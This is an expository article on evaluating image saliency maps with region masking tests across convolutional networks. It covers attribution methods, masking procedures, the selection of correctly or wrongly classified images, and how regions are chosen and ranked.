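# Evaluating image saliency by masking regions across convolutional networks

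## What a region masking test measures

A saliency map is an array of scores for how important each pixel or region of an image is to a neural network's output. Many papers call it an attribution map or heatmap. Researchers lay these maps over photographs, usually in colour, to show which parts led a classifier to answer "goldfish" or "car". Many methods produce them, and two methods can give quite different maps for the same image and network.

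A region masking test checks a saliency map by covering the regions that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and recording how far the network's score for the correct class falls. If the score hardly changes, the map has marked regions that the network did not need.

### From pixels to a score

These networks are mostly convolutional. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the standard design. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters over the output of the layer below (the convolution), sets negative responses to zero (the rectified linear function, or ReLU) and sometimes keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood (max pooling). This produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where in the image each filter responded. Zeiler and Fergus's network turned a colour image of 224×224 pixels into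 96 feature maps of 55×55 after the first layer, and 256 maps of 6×6 by the end of the convolutional part. Fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every value from below, then reduced those 9,216 numbers to one raw score per class.

That raw score is the logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits $S_1, S_2, \dots$ of all classes into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

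The true-class score in a masking test is either the logit or the probability of the image's labelled class, and masking can change one without changing the other. Take three classes with logits 5, 2 and 1. The first class has a probability of about 94%. If masking raises the second logit from 2 to 5, the first class drops to just under 50% although its own logit has not changed. If masking lowers all three logits by 2, the probability stays at 94% although the evidence for the class has shrunk. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits when they generated images to maximise a class score, because a probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

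### Where the maps come from

The simplest maps measure how sensitive the logit is to each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues take the derivative of the class logit with respect to every colour value in the image and give each pixel the largest absolute derivative across its three channels. One backward pass computes the whole map. But a derivative only describes the effect of very small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate this limitation in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and the input gets no credit for the increase.

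Input×Gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of what setting the input to zero would do to the output. In the one-input example it still gives zero. Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, gets round this by collecting the gradient along a straight line from a reference image $x'$, often plain black, to the actual image $x$:

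$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the input receives 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the values in the map add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and for the reference.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back down the network. Each unit divides its share among the units below in proportion to how much each contributed to its activation. This follows a conservation rule, which Samek, Montavon and colleagues compare to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020). Variants of LRP differ in how they handle negative contributions and near-zero denominators. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based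 attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that one variant, ε-LRP, is equivalent to Input×Gradient in any network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, so a results table that lists both can be reporting the same method twice.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works on a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It averages the gradient of the class logit over each feature map, uses these averages as weights in a sum of the feature maps, and sets negative values in the result to zero. The resulting map has the same resolution as the layer, 14×14 for VGG, so it must be enlarged to fit the image.

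Occlusion and RISE need no gradients. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and assigns that patch the resulting drop in score. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) covers the image with many random masks and defines a pixel's importance as the network's average score over the masks that leave that pixel visible. Both methods build their maps by masking the image, much as a masking test does later, so good results in such a test may partly reflect this similarity.

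### The networks that recur

These tests often use five families of network. VGG is a plain stack of small filters. ResNet adds skip connections, which add a block's input to its output and made much deeper networks trainable. Inception runs filters of several sizes in parallel. DenseNet feeds each layer's output to all later layers in the same block. BagNet is a ResNet with most of its 3×3 filters replaced by 1×1 filters, so each position in its last feature map depends only on a small patch of the image. The table gives a common member of each family, for images of 224×224 pixels (299×299 for Inception).

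| Network | Layers with weights | Skip connections | Batch normalisation | Receptive field | Last feature map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 16 | none | not in the original | 196 pixels | 14×14 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | added to the output | yes | over 400 pixels | 7×7 |
| Inception-v3 | over 40 | none | yes | wider than the image | 8×8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 121 | joined to later inputs | yes | wider than the image | 7×7 |
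| BagNet-33 | about 50 | added to the output | yes | 33 pixels | 24×24 |

The receptive field is the width of the image area that can influence one position in the last feature map. The receptive field of ResNet-50 is so wide that one covered square can in principle affect nearly every position in that map. BagNet-33 scores each 33×33-pixel patch separately and averages the scores, so a covered square changes only the scores of patches that overlap it. The size of the last feature map also limits how many distinct values Grad-CAM has for ranking regions at that layer, with 196 on VGG-16 and 49 on ResNet-50. After training, batch normalisation rescales a network's activations using averages stored from the training images, and these may be a poor fit for a photograph with half its area blacked out.

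### Why cover the image at all

A region masking test measures the faithfulness of a saliency map, meaning how well the map reflects what the network used, as opposed to what a person would look at. There is no reference map to compare it with because, as Samek and colleagues point out, an expert would already have to understand how the network decides in order to make one. The test instead experiments on the network itself. A saliency map amounts to a prediction about how the network's score will change when parts of the image are removed, so the experimenter masks those parts and measures the change.

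Other common tests rely on human annotators or users. In the pointing game, which Selvaraju and colleagues and Petsiuk and colleagues both use, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls on the object that annotators have marked. Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether the maps helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one. These tests are useful, but they measure whether a map finds objects or helps its readers, not whether it shows what the network relied on. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network answers "car" partly because of the road, a faithful map marks the road, and comparing that map with the box around the car will lower its score.

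Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique built on statistics of local image features. On photographs of boats, the older classifier had an average precision of 71%, against 77% for the deep network. LRP maps for the older classifier put most of the relevance on the water below the boat, while those for the deep network put it on the boat. This could mean that the older classifier relied on the water, or that LRP had failed on that classifier. Bach and colleagues had already tested the maps by replacing image regions with noise in the order the maps gave, and the score fell faster than it did under random orders. Without this check there would be little reason to trust the comparison, though it doesn't prove that the water matters in any particular photograph.

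A third option is to choose a method by its mathematical properties instead of by experiment. Sundararajan and colleagues did this because they distrusted both kinds of test. A score may drop after masking only because the network was not trained on such pictures, and they found no empirical test that could separate this effect from a bad network or a bad map. They instead derived Integrated Gradients from axioms, one of which is that an input that alone accounts for a change in the output must receive some credit. Their concern about unfamiliar pictures is serious, and it strongly affects the choice of what to cover a region with. The axioms also have limits. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several different sets of axioms lead to the same formula, but that each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. A method can also satisfy every axiom and still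 rank the regions of a photograph poorly.

### From grey squares to region perturbation

Covering parts of an image is an older technique than most of the saliency maps it is now used to test. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. In one picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's answer became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. They also used the square to check a separate technique for drawing the pattern that excites a feature map. When the square covered that pattern in the image, the feature map's activity fell, which they took as confirmation that the drawings were genuine.

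*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the paper that introduced LRP, extended the test from covering one place to covering many in ranked order. It used images of handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel is either black or white, coded as 1 and −1, so a pixel's information can be removed by multiplying its value by −1. The procedure became known as pixel flipping. On about two thousand test images of threes and fours, the score of the correct digit fell steeply when the pixels with the highest relevance were flipped first, and only slowly when the pixels with relevance near zero were.

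A variant of the experiment used only pixels outside the digit's strokes. Flipping the highest-ranked of these also lowered the score quickly, and it turned threes into eights, since the blank space on the left of a three helps distinguish it from an eight. Comparing the map with an outline of the digit would have counted those blank pixels as errors, so the paper rejects object outlines as a standard for evaluating maps.

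Photographs have no equivalent flip. According to the same paper, a grey box may mask a flower well but will do little to a grey road or the fur of a koala. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, addressed this by replacing 9×9-pixel squares with random colours and averaging over ten repetitions. They named the procedure region perturbation and used it to compare three kinds of map with each other and with a random order of squares. Most later tests are variations on this procedure.

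### The procedure, step by step

1. Take a trained network and a set of labelled images, and leave the network's weights as they are.
2. Run each intact image through the network and record its true-class score, as a logit or as a probability. (Some papers follow the class that the network predicted, which comes to the same thing when the prediction is right.)
3. Compute a saliency map of the image for that class.
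4. Divide the image into regions, which may be single pixels, square patches or irregular segments, and give each region one number, for instance the sum of the map inside it.
5. Sort the regions. Most-important-first order (MoRF or MIF in papers) starts with the highest number, and a good map should then make the score fall fast. Least-important-first order (LeRF or LIF) starts with the lowest, and a good map should keep the score high for long.
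6. Replace the first region with a fill, such as black, the dataset's mean colour, noise, a blur or a computed guess at the missing content (inpainting). Run the altered image through the network and record the score.
7. Cover the next region while the earlier ones stay covered, and carry on until a chosen share of the image has gone.
8. Plot the score against the share of the image masked. This is the masking curve. Average it over all images and, if a single number is wanted, take the average fall in score over all steps, known as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).
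9. Repeat steps 6 to 8 with the regions in random order. The resulting random-order baseline shows how much of the fall comes from covering any part of the picture at all.

Researchers use this procedure for two comparisons. In the first, they test several maps on one network. The images, fill and weights stay the same and only the order in which regions are masked changes, so a difference between two masking curves must come from the maps, though it may still depend on the fill.

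When researchers run the test on several networks, the map, the score of the intact image and the network's reaction to the fill all change at once. In their 2015 paper, Samek and colleagues followed one network through its training and found that AOPC correlated with accuracy. They suggested that AOPC might help to judge how well a network performs, "at least for classifiers that were based on the same network topology". A comparison of VGG with ResNet does not meet that condition.

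## Choosing the images, and why tests keep to correctly classified ones

A masking test needs many images because the curve for one photograph doesn't reliably predict the curve for another, but computing time limits how many can be used. Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three datasets, with 100 masked squares per image and ten repetitions. This required about five million runs through the network for each kind of map on each dataset. More recent tests range from 200 images in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) to 5,000 per network in *Less is More* (2025), which introduced the LiMA saliency method.

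The source of the images can change how well a saliency map scores. Samek and colleagues tested a network trained on MIT Places, a collection of scenes, on images from that collection and from another, SUN397. Gradient maps did better than a random order on MIT Places, at least over the first steps, but worse on SUN397. They suggest that SUN397 images differ from the network's training images, which makes its gradients unreliable there. Maps also improved less on random order for both scene collections than for ImageNet, the set of photographs in 1,000 classes that most of these tests use. A cluttered kitchen contains evidence for "kitchen" almost everywhere, so it matters less where the masking starts.

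Many researchers drop every image in their dataset that the network misclassifies. They do this for several reasons, some of which matter only when the test compares networks.

### What masking does to a misclassified image

If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.03, masking can lower it by at most 0.03, even with a perfect map. *Less is More* therefore omits its most-important-first test for misclassified images, because their true-class scores are "already very low" before any masking.

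Masking can also raise the score. Suppose a photograph labeled "cat" shows a dog and a cat, and the network has only these two classes. The dog has a logit of 4 and the cat a logit of 3, so the network predicts "dog". Masking the dog lowers the dog logit to 1, and masking the cat lowers the cat logit to 0.

| What is masked | Dog logit | Cat logit | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
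| nothing | 4 | 3 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| the dog | 1 | 3 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| the cat | 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.731 |

Masking the dog raises the score for the true class, cat, from 0.269 to 0.881, although the cat logit is unchanged. The test records this as a fall of −0.612. If a map correctly ranks the cat as the most important region for "cat", masking the cat first lowers the score by 0.251, and masking the dog next returns it to its starting value of 0.269. The average fall is therefore small, even though the map is nearly as good as it could be.

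The test can still distinguish a good map from a bad one with this image and network, because an order that starts with the dog does much worse than one that starts with the cat. The cat's logit falls only when the cat is masked, so tracking logits removes both the floor at zero and the artificial rise in this idealised case. In a real network, masking the dog might also change the cat's logit.

Correctly classified images can also contain objects from rival classes. If the same photograph were labeled "dog", the true class's score would start at 0.731, and masking the cat would raise it to 0.982. The rise is smaller only because the score starts closer to its maximum.

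Dividing by the starting score doesn't solve the problem. *A-FMI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) divides the true-class probability of the masked image by that of the intact image, so every image reaches 1 when fully visible. For the cat with the dog masked, that ratio is 3.3. A true-class probability that rose from 0.01 to 0.5 would give a ratio of 50, enough to outweigh dozens of ordinary images in an average.

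Another problem arises when researchers compute the map for the class that the network predicted. For the photograph above, such a map ranks the dog as the most important region. Masking the dog then raises the score for "cat", so the map does badly on a test that tracks the true class, even though it correctly explains why the network answered "dog". *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) gives a real example, in which a network wrongly answered "prison" and the map for that answer highlighted a background that resembles prison bars. To check that map, one would mask the bars and see whether the score for "prison" falls, because the score for the labelled class does not show whether the map explains that answer.

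Researchers can avoid this mismatch by computing the map for the same class whose score they track, so it is more a reason to handle misclassified images carefully than to drop them. On correctly classified images, the predicted and true classes are the same, so the mismatch can't happen.

### How accuracy gets into the average

The best argument for the restriction concerns comparisons between networks. Take two networks whose true-class probability falls by 0.50 on average on the images they get right and by 0.02 on their errors. The maps work equally well on both. One network is right on 78% of images and the other on 60%, so the averages over all images are

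$$0.78 \times 0.50 + 0.22 \times 0.02 = 0.394$$

$$0.60 \times 0.50 + 0.40 \times 0.02 = 0.308$$

The gap of 0.086 is due to accuracy alone, not to any difference in the quality of the maps.

Real networks are often closer in accuracy than this. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) gives ImageNet accuracies of 71.59% for VGG-16 and 76.12% for ResNet-50. With the same falls of 0.50 and 0.02, these networks would score 0.364 and 0.385. The gap is modest, but papers on saliency methods often report differences of a similar size.

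Misclassified images distort a comparison of maps on a single network much less, because every map is tested on the same share of them. They mainly shrink the differences between maps. If one map produces a fall of 0.50 on correctly classified images and another a fall of 0.40, and both produce a fall of 0.02 on misclassified ones, then at 60% accuracy the difference between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. The better map still scores higher, unless the two maps behave differently on misclassified images.

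The result can still depend on accuracy even when misclassified images don't start with low scores. Samek and colleagues found that AOPC correlated with accuracy during training, although their test tracked the highest-scoring class whether or not it was correct. They suggest that a well-trained network responds to the relevant structures in an image, while a poorly trained one relies on statistics of the whole image. Growing confidence might also explain part of the correlation, because a higher starting score has further to fall.

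### The case for keeping the errors

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) argues from the definition of faithfulness that a saliency map should reflect the network's decision whether that decision is right or wrong. The study tested saliency methods on a transformer (a network that exchanges information between image patches instead of sliding filters over them) that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". It used all 116 test samples, even though the network's accuracy was only 0.57 and it missed nearly half of the malignant cases.

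The maps still did better than a random order. When the researchers removed patches from the transformer's computation, the average area under the masking curve was 0.336 for Grad-CAM and 0.512 for random masking, where lower is better. So a test can detect useful maps even when the network gets more than four in ten answers wrong. Poolpol and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the same maps would perform best on a stronger network.

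Samek and colleagues warn that heatmap quality depends on the classifier and that a random classifier will give random heatmaps. This conflicts with the view above only if "quality" means that a map should look sensible to a person, because a random-looking map may be faithful to a network that has learned nothing.

The argument from definition shows that a saliency method should also work on misclassified images, so leaving them out is a gap in the evidence. That doesn't make a fall in true-class probability a good measure of faithfulness on those images, and the cat and dog example suggests that it often isn't.

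### Four conventions and their costs

The simplest restriction is to keep, for each network, only the images it classifies correctly. *Less is More* takes five such images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, separately for each of nine networks. Taking the same number from every class is sensible, because a random draw from all the correctly classified images would give a class with 45 of its 50 validation images classified correctly three times the weight of a class with 15.

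Keeping only the images each network classifies correctly means that each network is tested on a different set. A network with 78% accuracy keeps many images that a network with 60% accuracy misclassifies, and those extra images are probably harder. If scores fall faster or slower on hard images, differences in accuracy still affect the comparison through the choice of images.

To prevent this, researchers can keep only the images that all the compared networks classify correctly. For two networks with accuracies of 78% and 60%, this shared set contains between 38% and 60% of the dataset, depending on how much their errors overlap. The set shrinks with every network added, and one weak network can remove a large part of it for all the others. The old scores then no longer apply, because they came from a different set of images.

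A shared set also favours easy pictures. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, 2021) reports that 46.0% of the ImageNet validation images were "trivial", meaning every network studied got them right, and 11.5% were "impossible", meaning every network got them wrong. The networks' decisions showed pronounced differences only after both groups were removed. A shared correct set consists entirely of trivial images. Two networks can still use different parts of a picture to reach the right answer, so a masking test on the shared set can find differences between them, but not those that appear only on harder images. People were 81.4% accurate at predicting which images were trivial and which impossible for convolutional networks, so the shared set probably looks easy to people too.

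Some researchers also select images by confidence. According to Hesse and colleagues, Böhle and colleagues used only the 250 images classified correctly with the most confidence, to get around differences in calibration (how closely a network's probabilities match how often it is right). Szandała (2021), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Saliency Visualizations with Gradual Extrapolation*, ran a pixel-flipping test on 1,000 random ImageNet images that VGG-16 classified with a confidence of 1.00. All the curves then start at 1, the maximum, so no rival class can push the score higher.

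Hesse and colleagues object that such images may not represent the rest, and that this selection bias could alter the scores. A set of 250 images would be one in 200 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Hesse and colleagues' own measure, the in-domain single-deletion score, uses the full validation set.

A second problem arises when the test tracks probabilities. Suppose the true class leads its only rival by 8 logits, which gives it a probability of 0.9997. Masking an important region that halves this lead lowers the probability only to 0.982, so the masking curve barely moves. On images the network classifies very confidently, the early part of the curve can therefore be flat for both good and mediocre maps.

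The last convention keeps every image and tracks the class the network predicted. Samek and colleagues did this in their main comparison, so they needed no labels for the test images. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* also tracks the predicted class. With Grad-CAM maps, the area under its most-important-first curve was 0.081, compared with 0.211 for a random order. The experimenter has to fix the class before masking begins, because the network's top prediction may change as regions are masked.

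The predicted class has the highest score by definition, so when a test tracks it, misclassified images no longer start with a score near zero. In the example above, the score for "dog" falls by 0.612, from 0.731 to 0.119, when the dog is masked. The same mask raises the true class's score by the same amount. Poolpol and colleagues are right to list the choice between predicted and true class among the decisions that affect a test's outcome.

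If a test includes misclassified images, its result averages over the regions behind right answers and those behind wrong ones. This average hides the difference if a method explains right answers well and wrong ones badly. Networks also tend to be less confident in their wrong answers, so differences in confidence still affect how far the score falls when a region is masked. Researchers can reveal both problems by reporting the two groups separately, but they need labels to do so.

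Correctly classified images, sampled evenly across classes, are a reasonable default for comparing saliency maps on one network. When comparing networks, it would be safer to report results both on the images each network classifies correctly and on the images they all classify correctly. If the results differ between the two sets, they depend at least partly on the choice of images.

### Tests on misclassified images

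Testing only correctly classified images leaves open whether saliency maps are faithful when the network is wrong, which is when someone trying to fix the network needs them most. ResNet-50 misclassifies nearly a quarter of ImageNet images.

Misclassified images may behave differently. In an experiment with ImageBind, a network that matches images with text and other media, *Less is More* uncovered 1,000 correctly classified and 1,000 misclassified images region by region. It counted the steps at which an extra region lowered the response for the target class by more than 0.5. Such drops were more frequent on the misclassified images. A saliency map gives each region one fixed number, so it poorly describes a region whose effect depends on what else is visible. The paper notes, however, that a single region with a strong effect of its own could also cause a sudden change.

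The same paper scores saliency methods on 2,000 misclassified ImageNet images per network, with maps computed for the true class. It uses an insertion test, which starts from an empty image and uncovers the highest-ranked regions first, so the test still works when the starting score is low. A larger area under the curve is better. The table lists these results beside those for correctly classified images on ImageBind and two other networks that match images with text.

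| Method | CLIP, correct | CLIP, errors | ImageBind, correct | ImageBind, errors | LanguageBind, correct | LanguageBind, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiMA | 0.744 | 0.479 | 0.746 | 0.468 | 0.606 | 0.348 |
| RISE | 0.535 | 0.183 | 0.470 | 0.224 | 0.475 | 0.150 |
| ViT-CX | 0.441 | 0.124 | 0.428 | 0.113 | 0.349 | 0.082 |
| HSIC-Attribution | 0.440 | 0.106 | 0.441 | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.086 |
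| EAC | 0.435 | 0.109 | 0.456 | 0.112 | 0.434 | 0.172 |

Every score is lower on misclassified images. LiMA scores highest throughout, partly because it chooses regions by how well the visible part of the image matches the target class, which is nearly what an insertion test measures. The order of the other four methods is less stable. RISE leads them on correctly classified images for all three networks, but EAC overtakes it on the images LanguageBind misclassifies. On ImageBind, EAC is second of the four on correctly classified images and narrowly last on misclassified ones. Results on correctly classified images are therefore a rough guide to results on misclassified ones, at least for these networks, which are transformers. The paper gives no random-order baseline for misclassified images, so it is hard to judge the lowest scores.

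An earlier paper with the same main title, *Less is More* (2024), ran a similar test on 600 correctly classified and 400 misclassified photographs of birds. HSIC-Attribution had an insertion score of 0.684 on the correctly classified images and 0.145 on the misclassified ones. The paper also measured the highest probability the network gave the true class as regions were revealed one by one. For the misclassified images, this peak averaged 0.524 when the search used a plain 10×10 grid. So for many of these birds, showing only part of the photograph made the correct species the likely answer.

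That result is interesting, but a peak over many versions of an image is partly luck, and it doesn't establish why the network went wrong. The 2024 paper calls the parts left dark the cause of the error. The 2025 paper more cautiously treats such regions as counterfactual evidence about the network, not as formally identified causes. Its figures plot the scores of the true class and the wrongly predicted class together, which is better than plotting either alone because the reader can see whether a region raises the true class's score or only lowers the wrong class's score.

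Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, explain errors by changing values inside the network instead of covering parts of the image. They take a misclassified bird or dog, find the position in the last convolutional layer that contributes most to the network's answer, and replace the values there with similar ones from correctly classified images. They repeat this until the answer is correct, up to 100 times. For a cactus wren that the network took for a roadrunner, comparing the results before and after the replacements suggested that the head led to the wrong answer and the area around the foot supported the right one. They also ran masking tests on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, with 500 images from standard bird and dog datasets, and their method had the best insertion score in three of the four combinations of network and dataset. Those scores do not separate misclassified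 images from the rest, so they support the explanations of errors only indirectly.

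## Choosing the regions and the order in which to mask them

After choosing the images, researchers decide whether to mask single pixels, square patches or irregular segments. The choice affects the test's running time and can change which saliency map scores best.

### Pixels, squares and segments

Pixel flipping worked on black-and-white digits, but neighbouring pixels in photographs mostly carry the same information, so removing one pixel deprives a network of almost nothing. Rieger and Hansen (2020) conclude in *IROF* that a single pixel's relevance doesn't indicate how important the whole feature is.

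Masking pixels one by one is also slow. Samek and colleagues' 9×9 squares each cover 0.157% of the image, which fits an image of 227×227 pixels:

$$\frac{9 \times 9}{227 \times 227} = \frac{81}{51{,}529} \approx 0.00157$$

In one experiment, 100 masking steps covered 15.7% of each image, and two configurations of the test took about 36 hours on a machine with 20 processor cores. Masking a whole image one pixel at a time would take 51,529 steps, or about two years at that speed. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a fixed number of steps for large images, so each step removes many pixels.

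A 4×4 grid takes far less computation, with only 16 steps. Each patch covers 6.25% of the image, about as much as forty of the 9×9 squares, so three patches hide more than Samek and colleagues hid in their whole test. But any map that puts the object in roughly the right part of the image will give the same first patches, so the test can't distinguish a precise map from a vague one.

Segments, or superpixels, are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes them as coarser than pixels but finer than a division of the image into whole objects. Rieger and Hansen cut each image into segments with SLIC, a fast clustering algorithm, and mask them in order of importance. They compared this with masking squares and single pixels by checking how clearly each test distinguished a gradient map from a random choice. Each test masked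 the top 10% of segments or squares, or an equivalent number of pixels, on forty images.

| Region | Fill | t-statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| segments | dataset mean | 5.44 | 0.0000036 |
| squares | dataset mean | 2.77 | 0.0087 |
| pixels | dataset mean | 2.10 | 0.043 |
| pixels | black | 1.92 | 0.062 |
| segments | black | 1.58 | 0.12 |

With the mean colour as the fill, segments did much better than squares or pixels, but with black they did worse than pixels. The paper states that all five p-values are below 0.05, but the two for black are not. A lower p-value means only that the test separates the map from a random choice more reliably, not that the network itself works with anything like these segments.

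A segment test also depends on the segmentation algorithm. Rieger and Hansen got similar results with a second algorithm in preliminary experiments, but say that a more thorough study is needed. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019), a saliency method that builds its map from segments, divides each image six times at different scales to avoid relying on one segmentation. It also widens every segment by five pixels to include its edges, because the scores on the two sides of a thin edge are often related. Masking a segment may also leave a hole that keeps the object's outline and so reveals its class.

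*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) applies SLIC to the average edge map of a test set, so that every image has the same regions and their ranks can be compared across images. This makes most sense when the images are aligned, as medical scans often are. In ordinary photographs, the average edges would rarely match the objects.

### Turning pixel scores into a region score

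Combining pixel scores within a region reduces noise. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) argues that this works because segmentation algorithms use no labels, so the boundaries they draw are unrelated to the errors in the saliency map. Averaging 81 pixels would make the error nine times smaller if their errors were independent, but errors in neighbouring pixels are usually correlated, so the real gain is smaller.

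Kapishnikov and colleagues showed that a single pixel's score can be unreliable. They constructed functions of two equally important pixels, where changing either one sharply lowers the output. Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of the pixels a score of zero, because the method also depends on how the function behaves far from the actual image. The researchers found that scores were more reliable when summed over larger regions.

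The sum, mean and maximum can each put a different region first. Suppose region A has 1,000 pixels that each score 0.2, region B has 100 pixels that each score 0.8, and region C has 100 pixels, one with a score of 5 and the others with 0.1. The sum ranks A first, the mean ranks B first, and the maximum ranks C first.

| Region | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| B | 80 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
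| C | 14.9 | 0.149 | 5 |

The maximum is risky with a noisy map because one stray pixel can put its whole region at the top of the ranking. The choice between sum and mean depends on the horizontal axis of the masking curve. If the pixel scores are right and add up, masking A lowers the network's score by 200 and masking B lowers it by 80. A should therefore go first if the axis shows the number of regions masked. If it shows the area masked, B should go first, because masking 100 pixels lowers the score by 80 in B but only 20 in A.

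Rieger and Hansen rank segments by mean saliency but plot the score against the number of segments removed. This mismatch matters little if the segments are similar in size, as SLIC segments usually are. With squares of equal size, ranking by sum or by mean always gives the same order.

### Why a 7×7 map can't rank pixels

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM produces 49 values, one for each 32×32 square of a 224×224 image. Ranking individual pixels requires enlarging this map to 50,176 values, which adds no information from the network. If the software copies each value across its square, the square's 1,024 pixels tie, and their order depends on the sorting routine. If it blends neighbouring values smoothly, the order within a square depends on the blending formula. A pixel-scale test therefore partly measures how the researchers resized the map.

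Squares of 9×9 pixels have the same problem, since about a dozen of them fit into one Grad-CAM cell. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, so many cells may tie at the bottom of the ranking, which would make the start of a least-important-first order arbitrary.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that Grad-CAM marks important regions without following object boundaries, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, produce noisy boundaries. A test that masks 32×32 squares is fair to Grad-CAM but does not measure any correct fine detail in the other two maps. Researchers comparing coarse and fine maps could test all of them at the coarse scale, and also test at a finer scale those with values computed at that resolution.

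### Negative scores

In maps from LRP and Integrated Gradients, a negative score marks evidence against the class. Kapishnikov and colleagues show this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. For the class "cat", the Integrated Gradients scores sum to a positive number inside the box around the cat and a negative number inside the box around the dog, so hiding the dog should raise the network's score for "cat".

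Suppose a map gives the cat +6, the grass +1 and the dog −4, and each value is exactly what that region contributes to the score. The intact image then scores 3 and a fully masked image scores 0. Researchers can rank the regions by their signed values or by their absolute values.

| Ranking, most important first | Order | Score after each step | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| signed | cat, grass, dog | −3, −4, 0 | 5.33 |
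| absolute | cat, dog, grass | −3, 1, 0 | 3.67 |

The map is perfect in both rows, but the absolute ranking gives it a worse result because masking the dog early pushes the score back up. A signed ranking is the right choice for a test that counts falls in the score, while an absolute ranking suits one that measures changes in either direction. In a least-important-first test, the signed ranking starts with the dog, and the score rises from 3 to 7 before it falls.

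In a plain gradient map, a negative derivative means that increasing the pixel's value would lower the score, not that the pixel is evidence against the class. Samek and colleagues discarded the signs in the gradient maps they tested, so those maps contain no negative scores to rank.

Papers can be unclear about which ranking they use. Rieger and Hansen describe a segment's score as its mean importance, but their formula adds up absolute values. Gevaert and colleagues also write "average" beside a formula with absolute values. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) describes Rieger and Hansen's measure as an average of the scores, without mentioning absolute values. For a segment with half its pixels at +1 and half at −1, the plain average is 0 and the formula gives 1. Two researchers could therefore mask the segments in different orders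 while believing they are running the same test.

### Masking regions alone or together

Instead of leaving covered regions in place, researchers can restore each one before covering the next, as occlusion does. Samek and colleagues write the cumulative version as:

$$x^{(k)} = g(x^{(k-1)}, r_k)$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $r_k$ is the $k$-th region in the ranking, and $g$ masks that region. Both procedures run the network once per region.

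Covering one region at a time keeps each image close to the original, but it can miss the importance of regions that duplicate each other. Suppose a photograph shows two goldfish, and either is enough for the network to classify the image as "goldfish". Hiding one fish doesn't change the score, so both seem unimportant when masked separately. Cumulative masking lowers the score, but only when the second fish is covered. The fall at that step reflects the loss of both fish, so it doesn't measure the importance of the second fish alone.

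Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, argue that any fixed ranking is limited because a pixel's importance depends on which other pixels are visible. In their example, two pixels from the sky and the water help to identify a ship more than two pixels from the ship itself. But when 62 pixels of the ship are already visible, two more from the ship are more useful than the sky and water pixels because they help to complete its outline.

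### Recomputing the map

Most tests compute the saliency map once, on the intact image. Researchers could instead recompute it after each masking step, so that the ranking reflects what the network uses in the partly masked image. In the goldfish photograph, a map of the intact image might highlight only the fish on the left. After the test masks that fish, a new map should highlight the fish on the right.

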